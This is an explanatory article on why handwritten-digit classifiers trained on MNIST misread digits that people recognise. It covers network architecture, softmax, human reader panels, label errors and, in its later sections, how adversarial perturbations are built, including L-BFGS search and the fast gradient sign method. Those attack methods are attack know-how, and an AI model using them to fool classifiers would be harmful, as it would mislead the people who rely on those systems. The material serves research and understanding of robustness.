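# Why image classifiers miss digits that people can read

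## How a network turns pixels into a digit label

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Nearly all classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions whose constants, called weights, come from training rather than from a programmer. Handwritten digit recognition is the classic small example, with tiny images and only ten labels, and networks have done it well since the 1990s. Yet a network that correctly labels more than 99% of unseen test digits will output 5 or 8 for a great many other images that anyone would read as a 3.

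### The image as 784 numbers

MNIST, the standard collection of digits, has 60,000 grey images for training and 10,000 for testing. The digits come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had put Census Bureau employees' writing in its training set and high-school students' messier writing in its test set. MNIST's makers mixed the two groups' digits, scaled each digit to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box, and placed its centre of gravity at the centre of a 28-by-28-pixel image.

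We can write each pixel's brightness as a number from 0 (bare background) to 1 (full ink). A 28-by-28 image is then a list of 784 numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with 784 coordinates, called pixel space. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, this space contains about 10^1888 different images, nearly all of which look like static.

### From pixels to features

The simplest classifier gives every pixel a weight for each digit and adds up the results. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, tried this on MNIST and got 12% of the test digits wrong. One problem is that the same stroke covers different pixels in different people's 3s. Their own network, LeNet-5, got 0.95% wrong. It is a convolutional network, meaning it applies the same small pattern of weights at every position in the image.

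A filter in the network's first layer covers a patch of the image 5 by 5 pixels in size, multiplies the 25 brightness values by 25 weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a function that keeps it within bounds. If the weights are positive in the left columns and negative in the right ones, the output is large where the patch has ink on the left and background on the right, as it does along the right-hand edge of a stroke. Sliding the filter over the whole image produces a map of these edges. LeNet-5's first layer has six filters, so it turns one image into six maps.

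The network then pools each map by averaging it over blocks of 2 by 2, which halves its height and width and blurs the exact position of whatever the filter picked up. LeCun and colleagues did this on purpose, and used a 7 to explain why. A reader can recognize a 7 from the end of a roughly horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right, and the end of a roughly vertical stroke lower down. The precise positions of these features don't help identify the digit, and may even make it harder because they differ from writer to writer.

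A second round of filters then works on the six blurred maps together, so its outputs depend on combinations of edges. After another pooling step, 400 numbers remain, each depending on a 16-by-16-pixel patch of the original image, which is large enough to hold one curve of a 3. Three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, reduce the 400 numbers to ten. The sizes below are those of the simplified modern version in *LeNet*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*.

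| Stage | Output | Trainable parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image | 28 × 28 | none |
| Six 5 × 5 filters | 6 maps of 28 × 28 | 156 |
| Pooling | 6 maps of 14 × 14 | none |
| Sixteen 5 × 5 filters over the six maps | 16 maps of 10 × 10 | 2,416 |
| Pooling | 16 maps of 5 × 5 | none |
| Fully connected layer | 120 numbers | 48,120 |
| Fully connected layer | 84 numbers | 10,164 |
| Fully connected layer | 10 numbers, one per digit | 850 |

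A feature is an intermediate quantity that the network computes and uses in its decision, such as the presence of an edge or an upper loop. Before networks like this one, engineers usually designed the features by hand and trained only the final classifier. LeCun and colleagues objected that accuracy then depended on the designer's ability to come up with good features, and that the work had to be redone for every new problem. LeNet-5 learns its filters during training instead. The training procedure, backpropagation, computes how a small change in each weight, in every layer, would change the error on the training images, and then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error. LeCun and colleagues therefore write that convolutional networks "can be seen as synthesizing their own feature extractor".

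People choose the size of the filters, their reuse across the image and the pooling in advance. Training then favours whatever features lower the error on the training images, whether or not a person would use them. When Dive into Deep Learning trained its LeNet on small grey pictures of clothing, some first-layer filters came to detect edges and others the garment's silhouette, which are features a person might also use. In the same chapter, the textbook applied one fixed random reordering to the 784 pixels of every picture, so that each looked like static, and trained the network afresh. Accuracy fell only from about 89–90% to about 85–86%. The experiment was meant to measure what convolution contributes, but the result also means that good accuracy is weak evidence that a network uses shapes a person could see. However, a network trained on intact pictures may rely on quite different features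 from one trained on scrambled ones.

Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed how the makers of MNIST had processed its images and found a rounding error that leaves the average digit half a pixel off centre. The shift makes no difference to a person reading the digits, but networks trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the standard MNIST test set.

### From features to one of ten labels

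The ten numbers at the end of the network are its logits, one raw score per digit. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all ten results.

As an example with only three digits, suppose the image is a 3 and the network gives logits of 1.0 for the digit 3, 2.2 for 5 and 0.3 for 8. (These logits come from Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, where the classes are cat, chicken and dog.) Softmax exponentiates the logits to get 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, then divides each by their sum, 13.09. The resulting probabilities are 0.21 for 3, 0.69 for 5 and 0.10 for 8. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the digit with the largest logit is always the most probable, and the network outputs 5.

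The margin measures the size of the mistake. It is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the others, here 1.0 − 2.2 = −1.2, and it is positive when the network's answer is right and negative when it is wrong. Training on an example like this would raise the logit for 3 and lower each of the other two in proportion to the probability the network had wrongly assigned to that class.

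Subtracting 5 from every logit gives −4.0, −2.8 and −4.7. All three scores are now low, as if the image contained little evidence of any digit, but the probabilities are still 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so its output doesn't reflect a uniform lack of evidence, and the probabilities across the available digits must add up to 1. An ordinary classifier of this kind has no "none of these" option, so it returns a digit even for a scribble or a letter.

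Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, called such networks closed-set and gave the example of a network that had no category for rocks and labelled a picture of rocks as a baseball. They found that rejecting images whose probabilities are all low helps somewhat, but researchers had already constructed meaningless-looking images that networks assign to a class with high confidence.

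The original LeNet-5 computed ten distances instead of logits. Each measured how far the 84 numbers of the last hidden layer were from a fixed target pattern for one digit, and the smallest distance determined the label. This made it possible to detect an image that was far from all ten targets, and LeCun and colleagues gave the rejection of non-characters as one reason for the design. Most later classifiers use softmax instead, and those allowed to abstain need an extra mechanism to do so.

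A softmax network misclassifies a 3 only by giving another digit a higher score. The logit for 3 may drop sharply because the features that support it are missing. Or it may stay high while the logit for 5 rises above it, as with logits of 9.0, 10.2 and 8.3, which give the same probabilities as before. These two cases need different explanations, but the label alone doesn't show which one occurred.

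### Misses and false alarms

Whether the network is wrong depends on what people see in the image. For the digit 3 there are four combinations.

| | Network outputs 3 | Network outputs another digit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **People read a 3** | correct | false negative for 3 |
| **People do not read a 3** | false positive for 3 | correct as far as 3 is concerned |

A false negative for a digit is an image that people read as that digit but the network labels as something else. A false positive is an image that the network labels as that digit but people do not read that way. Because the network must assign every image to a digit, each false negative is also a false positive for another digit. For example, a clear 3 labelled 5 is a false negative for 3 and a false positive for 5. A scribble that resembles no digit is a false positive for whichever digit the network assigns it to. The bottom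 right cell can also contain errors that don't involve 3, such as a 7 labelled 1.

The same two terms appear in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately constructed to make a network answer wrongly. In their survey *Adversarial Examples*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) used "false positive" for images that people cannot recognise but the network labels with high confidence, and "false negative" for images that people can recognise but the network cannot. They noted that most adversarial images are false negatives. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had already called such images "adversarial negatives" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that started modern work on the subject.

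### Distances in pixel space

Pixel space can be pictured as a sheet of paper divided by a wavy line. The network outputs 3 for every point left of the line and 5 for every point right of it. The line is the decision boundary, where the two logits are equal. It can curve because the network has hidden layers; without them, it would be straight. An ordinary image of a 3 is a dot just left of the line. A perturbation, the list of changes to the 784 pixels, is an arrow from that dot to a point across the line, and the tip of the arrow is the changed image. The margin, which is the logit for 3 minus the logit for 5, is positive at the dot, zero at the line and negative at the tip. If people still read the changed image as a 3, it is a false negative.

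The margin is a difference between scores, while distance measures how far an image is from the decision boundary. Doubling every logit doubles the margin but leaves the boundary, and therefore the distance, unchanged. Measuring distance requires a norm, and two are common. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. These norms can rank the same two perturbations in opposite order. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8, while turning one background pixel to full ink gives 1 for both. Szegedy and colleagues reported the L2 norm divided by 28, the square root of the number of pixels (784), which gives a typical change per pixel.

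Neither norm measures how noticeable a change is to people. Moving a vertical stroke, two pixels wide and twenty high, one pixel to the side changes twenty pixels from ink to background and twenty from background to ink. This change has an L2 norm of about 6.3, more than twice that of the faint change to every pixel, but a reader would hardly see that the stroke had moved.

### High accuracy and many misses

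Digit recognition is close to solved by the usual measure. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) described MNIST as too easy for current research because people recognise essentially all of its digits and the best models miss only a few odd test images. LeNet-5's test error fell to 0.8%, or 82 images, after its makers added distorted copies of the digits to the training set.

Yadav and Bottou tested whether twenty-five years of tuning on the same 10,000 test images had made classifiers look more accurate than they are. The original test set had contained 60,000 digits, and they recovered the 50,000 that nobody had used. A version of LeNet-5 with an error of 0.82% on the standard test set had an error of 1.08% on the recovered digits, or about 540 misses in 50,000. That is slightly worse but still roughly 99% correct, so the high accuracy is real for digits that people wrote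 on those forms.

Szegedy and colleagues reported that, for every network they studied and every image they tried, they could find an image that the network mislabelled but that was hard to tell from the original by eye. The six digit classifiers in their main comparison were not convolutional, and their test errors ran from 1.54%, for a network with two hidden layers, to 20%, for a linear classifier. Later researchers found the same effect in convolutional networks with accuracy above 99%. Szegedy and colleagues asked how images that look just like the regular ones can confuse a network that generalises well.

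The two facts are compatible. Test accuracy is the share of images classified correctly among those that a particular group of writers produced, and it puts almost no constraint on how the network classifies the rest of the 10^1888 possible images. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that the missed images are extremely improbable, so a test set hardly ever contains one, but so densely packed that one lies close to virtually every test digit, much as there is a rational number close to every real number. They admitted that they had no deep understanding of how often such images occur. Even if the guess is right, it explains only why the test set doesn't reveal the misses, not why training leaves a decision boundary so close to an ordinary 3 that images just across it still look like 3s to people.

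## Confirming that people read the digit and the network does not

Running a network on an image shows what the network outputs, but not what people read in the image. Researchers have often judged that by looking at the image themselves. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) noted that little work had tested people on adversarial images, even though what makes these images interesting depends on an assumption about what people would see.

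A researcher who knows which digit an image started as is a poor judge of how others will read it. It is safer to ask several readers who know neither the label nor the network's answer, put the same question to all of them, and decide beforehand how many must agree. Someone also has to check the dataset's label, since a wrong label makes a correct answer look like a miss.

### How many readers it takes

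Suppose ten people look at an image and nine of them say "3". The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of all readers who would say "3" runs from about 55.5% to 99.7%, so nearly half of all readers could still call the image something else. If the true share were 55.5%, nine or more people in a panel of ten would say "3" about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 99.7%, at least one would disagree about 2.5% of the time.

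| Readers who say "3" | Exact 95% interval |
| --- | --- |
| 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 9 of 10 | 55% to 99.7% |
| 45 of 50 | 78% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |

Even if every reader agrees, the panel needs at least 36 readers to bring the lower end of the confidence interval above 90%. The calculation also assumes that the readers answer independently and resemble the people the claim is about, so ten answers from one colleague count as one reader.

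### LeNet-5's 82 misses

LeCun and colleagues printed all 82 test digits that LeNet-5 got wrong, with the correct answer and the network's answer under each, so anyone looking at the figure sees the right answer along with the digit. They judged some of the digits ambiguous and several "perfectly identifiable by humans", though written in a style under-represented in the training set. They gave no count for either group and reported no independent readers.

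They concluded that more training data would bring further improvement. They had some evidence for this in the error curves from training the network on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 images. Adding 540,000 distorted copies, made by shifting, scaling, squeezing and shearing the originals, made the training set ten times as large but removed only about 13 misses, leaving 82. This is a weak test of their explanation, because a sheared copy of a digit is still in its writer's style, so styles that are rare among the originals stay rare among the copies.

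Much of the later improvement needed no extra data. In 2019, Yadav and Bottou measured the error rates below on the standard test set and on the 50,000 recovered test digits.

| Network | Standard test digits | Recovered test digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-5 variant | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best ensemble of three networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

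ResNet-18 and VGG-11, which are much deeper convolutional networks, trained on the same 60,000 images as the LeNet-5 variant, without distorted copies, and made about half as many errors. So the training set held enough information to classify many of the digits that the LeNet-5 variant missed. The ensemble, which combines three networks and used an enlarged training set, missed 24 of the standard test digits and about 160 of the recovered ones.

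Yadav and Bottou traced 4,999 of the 10,000 test digits to 48 Census Bureau employees, whose very clean digits contribute little to the total error. Most of the misses therefore come from the other half, which high-school students wrote. This fits the view that unusual handwriting contributes to the errors.

### Wrong labels among the misses

When only 24 misses remain, a few wrong labels matter. *Confident Learning* (2019) reported blatant label errors in MNIST's training set, which most researchers had assumed had none. Its method trains a network on part of the data, applies it to the rest, and lists the images whose given label gets a suspiciously low probability.

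In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used this method on ten test sets and had people check the results. It flagged 100 MNIST images. Five paid online workers compared each image with clear examples of the labelled digit and the digit the network suggested, then said whether they saw the first, the second, both or neither. A label counted as correct if at least three of the five saw the labelled digit.

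The workers upheld the label for 85 images and rejected it for 15. Among the 15, a majority chose the network's digit for ten and "neither" for three, and there was no majority for the other two. The error rate is therefore at least 0.15%, and could be higher because nobody checked the 9,900 images that the method didn't flag. This was the lowest rate of the ten datasets, which averaged at least 3.3%.

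The 85 upheld images are a promising place to look for false negatives, since the network gave their labels low scores and most workers saw the labelled digit. But three votes out of five is weak evidence, with an exact confidence interval from 15% to 95%. Northcutt and colleagues warn that a correction can be wrong even when all five workers agree.

How many of a network's misses could be label errors? Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, uses a simple relation:

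share of misses with a wrong label = (share of all images with a wrong label × fraction of those that the network misses) ÷ share of all images that the network misses.

If a network misses all 15 rejected images, they make up 0.15 ÷ 0.82, or 18%, of its misses at an error rate of 0.82%, and 62% at the ensemble's 0.24%. These shares are upper limits, since a network may reproduce some of the wrong labels, but they show why checking the labels becomes more important as networks improve.

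Guo measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes whose 50,000 validation images people have relabelled twice. According to the main relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the images that all 66 of Guo's classifiers missed, 61% had wrong labels, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% were clear-cut misses, meaning correctly labelled pictures of a single object. The relabelling is also fallible, since the two rounds agreed on whether a label was right for only 86% of images.

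Handwriting styles differ between countries, a difficulty that photographs don't have. *Classifier-Guided Visual Correction of Noisy Labels for Image Classification Tasks* (2018) describes an inspection of the 0.7% of MNIST images that a small convolutional network got wrong. The inspection found some mislabelled digits and a possible problem with the mixture of US and European writing styles. Many Europeans write a 1 with a long upstroke, which an American may take for a 7. A panel of readers from one country could therefore agree on a digit that the writer didn't intend.

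### Images that are two digits at once

Some images have no single right answer. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) calls an image truly ambiguous if more than one class has a nonzero probability of being correct. It distinguishes such images from mislabelled ones, whose given label has zero probability of being correct, and from invalid ones, to which no class applies.

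They also separate ambiguity, which depends on the image and the task, from closeness to a decision boundary, which depends on the particular network. A 3 that anyone would recognise can lie exactly on some network's boundary between 3 and 5, so a near-tie between two logits does not prove that the image is ambiguous.

MNIST contains few ambiguous digits. Weiss and colleagues checked by eye the 300 test images for which a classifier's probabilities were most spread out. They found 18 that might be ambiguous and considered only a few of those clearly so. The other 282 included invalid images and ordinary digits that the classifier had failed to classify confidently.

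To get more, they built a generator called AmbiGuess. It trains a separate autoencoder for each pair of digits, such as 3 and 8. An autoencoder is a pair of networks. Here, one compresses each image to two numbers, which give a point on a plane, and the other rebuilds the image from that point. Training clusters the 3s around one point, such as (−3, 0), and the 8s around another, such as (3, 0). Rebuilding an image from a point between the clusters tends to give a shape with features of both digits.

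Another network, the discriminator, supplies the labels. During training it learns to distinguish compressed images from random points drawn from the intended clusters. It can then estimate how well a new point fits each cluster. Scaling the two estimates to add up to 1 gives a label such as 0.55 for 3 and 0.45 for 8. The test set includes only images whose two probabilities differ by at most 0.25, so the most uneven label possible is 0.625 to 0.375.

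Weiss and colleagues tested four kinds of network on the images. After training on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous digits, the networks picked the more probable digit 53% of the time, close to a coin toss, but their two highest-scoring digits were the intended pair 95% of the time. For networks trained only on ordinary digits, that figure was 32%. An ordinary classifier therefore often gives a high score to a third digit when an image lies between two, which is a mistake even though the image is ambiguous.

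People still need to check the generated digits. Weiss and colleagues looked through 300 of them and considered only a few bad. One of these, meant to be half 0 and half 1, would look to most people like a plain 0 with a barely visible line inside it. They left a proper experiment with people to future work. Their definition also needs a threshold before it can be applied to a panel of readers, because otherwise one accidental wrong answer among a hundred readers would make a clear 3 "ambiguous".

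### How the question changes the answer

Zhou and Firestone recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments. In seven of them, they told participants about a machine that looks at pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, then asked them to work out the machine's answer rather than say what the image showed.

Zhou and Firestone tested people on 100 handwritten digits that other researchers had altered, changing up to 14% of the pixels, until a LeNet network changed its answer. They recruited 200 people and analysed 164, excluding those who hadn't finished or had clicked too fast. Participants saw an altered digit and chose which clean digit, other than the original, the network had classified it as. Overall, 89% of participants matched the network more often than chance, and participants as a group did so on 73% of the images.

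The task didn't let people give the digit they had read, so their answers don't show that they misread the digits as the network did. Zhou and Firestone describe the task as asking what people would have picked if they couldn't give their first impression. They also note that people in the original research had kept to the original reading. A person can see a 4, notice that the added marks look a bit like a 7, and answer "7" when 4 isn't allowed, so all 100 digits could still be false negatives.

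In another experiment, the researchers did ask "What is this?", using 48 fooling images, which are false positives that look meaningless to people. Even so, 90% of the 174 participants analysed matched the network more often than chance. However, they had to choose from 48 labels, which didn't include "nothing".

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, first objected to how agreement was counted. With 48 images and 48 labels, guessing produces one match on average, so a participant with two matches counted as agreeing with the network. They calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would also count as agreeing under this rule. They instead reported the average share of matches, which was 10% for the "What is this?" task, against 2% for guessing, and 16% for the altered digits, against 11% for guessing among nine digits. Zhou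 and Firestone were right that people match the network's labels more often than chance, but the effect on digits is small, even when the true digit is not an option.

Dujmović and colleagues also showed that people's agreement with the network can come mostly from the choice of alternative labels. They gave 200 people ten fooling images with four labels each. For half of the participants, the three wrong labels were random, and people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. For the other half, the wrong labels shared some visible feature with the image. For example, a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano" came with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". This group chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

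A further experiment, with 198 people in the analysis, included fooling images made for networks trained on MNIST and offered all ten digits as options. People agreed with the networks at chance level on noise-like images and only slightly above chance on regular patterns. These results concern false positives, but the choice of options also matters when testing missed digits, because people who can answer only "3" or "7" will call many smudges a 3.

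Viewing time also matters. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people photographs for 63 to 71 milliseconds, each followed by random patterns to cut off further processing. Participants then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. Some photographs were clean, and others had a perturbation that made an ensemble of ten networks choose the opposite class. As a control, some had the same kind of perturbation turned upside down, which adds just as much noise but hardly ever changed the test networks' answers.

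For cats and dogs, 29 of 35 participants were less accurate on the perturbed photographs than on the clean ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate on them than on the upside-down control. In another condition, neither available answer was correct, as when an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" appeared in a cat-or-dog session. People chose the class that the perturbation favoured more than half the time for all three pairs, so the extra mistakes weren't due to noise alone. Still, Dujmović and colleagues put the loss of human accuracy at under 10%, while networks misclassify such images with high confidence.

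Elsayed and colleagues say that people with unlimited time generally still see the original class. The same photograph can fool both the network and a hurried person but not an unhurried one, so a claim about what people read has to include how long they looked. Elsayed and colleagues counted an answer as a mistake if it differed from the label that people had given the clean photograph, assuming that a small perturbation doesn't change what the picture shows. That assumption is less safe for digits, because a few dark pixels that close the gaps on the left of a 3 turn it into an 8. Readers therefore have to judge the altered image itself.

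### Sorting a case

The procedure below uses 50 readers, about as many as labelled each image in a relabelling of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The agreement level is a convention, and the researcher can choose a different one before anyone sees the image.

1. Show the exact image that the network received, enlarged, to 50 readers who know neither its label nor the network's answer. Set no time limit. Ask "Which digit is this?" and offer all ten digits, "not a digit" and "can't tell".
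2. Look for a digit that at least 46 of the 50 readers give. This puts the lower end of the exact 95% interval just above 80%.
3. If no digit reaches 46 and the votes divide mainly between two or more digits, treat the image as **ambiguous**. If most readers answer "not a digit", it is invalid. A count just short of the line, such as 44, leaves the case open until a larger, fresh panel has seen the image.
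4. If the readers' digit differs from the label of an unaltered image, the case is a **label error**. Correct the label and compare it with the network's answer again, since the network may have been right. If the image is an altered one, the alteration may have changed the digit.
5. If the readers' digit matches the label and the network outputs another digit, the case is a **false negative**.

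## Small changes that make a network miss a digit

Confirmed false negatives are rare in a test set, so researchers who want more usually make them. They start with a digit the network classifies correctly and look for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify it.

### Searching for the nearest miss

Szegedy and colleagues posed the search as a minimisation problem. Let x be the original image, r the perturbation, f(x + r) the label that the network gives the changed image, and l a wrong label chosen beforehand. The problem is then:

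minimise the length of r, subject to f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r staying between 0 and 1.

The length of r is its L2 norm. If x is a 3 and l is 5, the solution is the image closest to that 3 that the network labels 5. Repeating the search for the other eight wrong digits and keeping the shortest r gives the smallest change that makes the network misread the 3.

Solving this exactly is hard. One reason is that the label gives a search nothing to follow, because it stays at 3 for a while and then jumps to 5. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with a penalty and minimised this sum:

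c × (length of r) + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is the quantity that training lowers. The search computes it for the wrong label, 5, so it falls smoothly as the network gives 5 a higher probability. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. When c is large, r stays too short to change the network's output from 3, but lowering c lets r grow until the output becomes 5. The search tries different values of c to find roughly where the label changes. For each value, a standard minimisation routine called L-BFGS adjusts all 784 pixel changes together, using the slope of the sum and keeping every pixel within its limits.

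This would give the exact answer if the loss had only one minimum, but a network's loss can have many, and the routine may stop at one that isn't the lowest. The length of the r it finds is therefore only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest miss, and a failed search would not prove that there is no miss nearby.

### How small the changes are

Szegedy and colleagues ran the search on six digit classifiers. Three were linear, with no hidden layers, and differed only in how heavily training penalised large weights. Two others had two hidden layers each, and the sixth applied softmax to an autoencoder's features. The distortion in the table is the average change per pixel (root mean square) that brought accuracy down to 0%. The last two columns show the error when random noise of the stated standard deviation replaced the constructed change.

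| Classifier | Test error | Distortion for 0% accuracy | Error with noise of 0.1 | Error with noise of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, light weight penalty | 7.4% | 0.062 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Linear, medium weight penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Linear, heavy weight penalty | 20% | 0.14 | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 0% | 5% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |
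| Autoencoder features with softmax | 1.9% | 0.086 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

The network with two layers of 100 units misclassifies 1.64% of test digits, but an average distortion of 0.058 is enough to make it misclassify every one. This distortion has an L2 norm of about 1.6 (0.058 × 28), a quarter of the norm of the change from moving a vertical stroke one pixel sideways.

Random noise does far less damage. Noise of 0.1, which is larger than the constructed change, causes this network no errors, and noise of 0.3, about five times as large as the constructed change, causes 5%. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, the digits were hardly readable, but 51% of them were still labeled correctly. The direction of a change evidently matters much more than its size, and random directions are almost never harmful.

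### The same images fool other networks

An image constructed to fool one network can also fool another, which suggests that a network's misses are not just accidents of its own training. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by giving each classifier the images they had made for the other five. The network with layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of the images made for the network with layers of 200 units, and the 200-unit network misclassified 6.6% of the images made for the 100-unit network. Both networks classified the unaltered digits perfectly.

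Some of the other figures are weaker evidence than they look. The linear classifier with the heavy weight penalty misclassified 21.1% of the images altered to fool the 100-unit network, but it misclassifies 21.2% when the images are unaltered.

For a stricter test, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained three networks. Networks A and B had different layer sizes and learned from the first half. Network C had the same layer sizes as A but learned from the second half. The researchers then made small changes to the test digits that caused the networks to miss them.

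| Test digits | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Smallest change that fools A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Change for A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Change for B, enlarged to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Change for C, enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest change that makes network A misread an image moves the image just across A's decision boundary. The same change would fool network C only if C's boundary were in almost the same place, so C's error rate of 5.9% is not surprising. Enlarging the change from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel raises C's error rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. Changing an image in a direction that fools one network therefore often fools another, even one trained on none of the same digits.

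Shared training data still makes a large difference. Enlarged changes made for A or B almost always make the other network miss the digit, even though the two have different layer sizes. Such changes work much less often between A and C, which have the same layer sizes but don't share training data.

### Many small changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that the strong nonlinearity of deep networks caused the misses, which they pictured as small "pockets" scattered through pixel space. They also calculated upper limits on how much each layer of AlexNet, an eight-layer network for photographs, could magnify a small change. The limits ranged from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth, and all eight multiplied together give about 790,000. But a large upper limit doesn't prove that any real image reaches it. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other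 papers (2014)*, a statistician's slides for a reading group, found the explanation unpersuasive because the limit applies to the whole of pixel space and doesn't describe what happens near a particular image. The limit also doesn't explain why different networks miss the same images.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed nearly the opposite cause, which is that networks are too linear. Their argument starts with a linear classifier, whose logit for each digit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. For a 3 that might be mistaken for a 5, subtract each pixel's weight for 5 from its weight for 3. Changing a pixel shifts the margin by the size of the change times this weight difference. To lower the margin as much as possible without changing any pixel by more than a fixed amount, one lightens every pixel with a positive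 difference and darkens every pixel with a negative one, always by the full amount. The total shift is

number of pixels × average absolute weight difference × change per pixel.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average absolute difference over the 784 pixels is 0.05 and that each pixel may change by 0.1. The margin then falls by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92. An image of a 3 that started with a margin of 3 ends up at −0.92, so the classifier outputs 5.

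If each change has a random sign instead, most of the contributions cancel. When all the weight differences are the same size, the typical shift is √784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.14. A margin of 3 is more than 21 times that, so random changes of this size will practically never cause a miss. The aligned changes produce a shift 28 times as large as the typical random one, a ratio equal to the square root of the number of pixels.

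The effect is weaker in practice because a background pixel at 0 cannot get lighter and a pixel of full ink cannot get darker. Most MNIST pixels are at or near one of these limits. If the limits block half the changes, and the remaining pixels have the same average weight difference, the margin falls by 1.96 rather than 3.92 and the classifier still labels the 3 correctly. It then misses the 3 only if the change per pixel exceeds 3 ÷ (392 × 0.05), or about 0.153.

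Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message in an ordinary-looking picture. The classifier responds to the signal that best matches its weights, even if other signals in the image are much stronger.

Deep networks aren't linear, but many have parts that are linear over wide ranges of input. The common rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Designers chose such units because their linearity makes networks easier to train, and Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it also makes networks easy to fool.

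### The fast gradient sign method

If a network is nearly linear around an image, one step should be enough to find a miss. The fast gradient sign method takes that step:

perturbation = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels)

The gradient is a list of 784 slopes, one per pixel. Each slope is the rate at which the loss for the correct digit rises as that pixel gets darker. Backpropagation, which training uses to compute slopes for the weights, can also compute them for the pixels. The method uses only the sign of each slope, darkening the pixel by ε if the sign is positive and lightening it by ε if negative. This takes one backward pass through the network, whereas the L-BFGS search takes many for each image.

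The fast gradient sign method shifts each pixel by a fixed amount, ε, in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. For a linear classifier that separates only two digits, no other perturbation with the same largest pixel change lowers the margin more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of test images. When they applied the method with an ε of 0.25, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the error rate rose to 99%.

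They then used the same ε on classifiers for all ten digits. A linear softmax classifier got 99.9% of the changed test digits wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network got 89.4% wrong, with a higher average confidence in its mistakes, 97.6%. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks got 91.1% wrong when the images were made to fool all twelve together. It still got 87.9% wrong when the images were made to fool just one member, so the twelve networks must have had much the same weakness.

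A change of 0.25 per pixel has an L2 norm of 7 if no pixel hits a limit, which is more than four times the average that Szegedy and colleagues needed for their 100-unit network. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this size by noting that MNIST pixels are almost all ink or background, so a pixel that moves by 0.25 is still clearly one or the other. They say that people read such images without difficulty but give no reader counts.

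### What linearity explains

The linear account explains why constructed changes have so much more effect than random noise, and why classifiers without hidden layers also fail, which extreme nonlinearity could not explain. It also predicts that a one-step method that takes little compute will work, and this method usually does.

Goodfellow and colleagues checked this more directly by moving one test image of a 4 by different amounts, ε, along a direction computed from the gradient, and plotting the maxout network's ten logits. The logits rose and fell in long straight segments, and once the network's answer was wrong, it stayed wrong over a wide range of ε. This would be expected if the misses fill broad regions rather than tiny pockets. However, the test covered only one image and one line through a 784-dimensional space.

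Broad regions would also help explain why different networks miss the same altered digits. A perturbation only has to point roughly the right way and be long enough, so a direction that works for one network has a fair chance of working for another. But networks also tend to output the same wrong digit. To explain this, Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the networks all resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce, and that this classifier's weights come out much the same whichever part of the data it is trained on.

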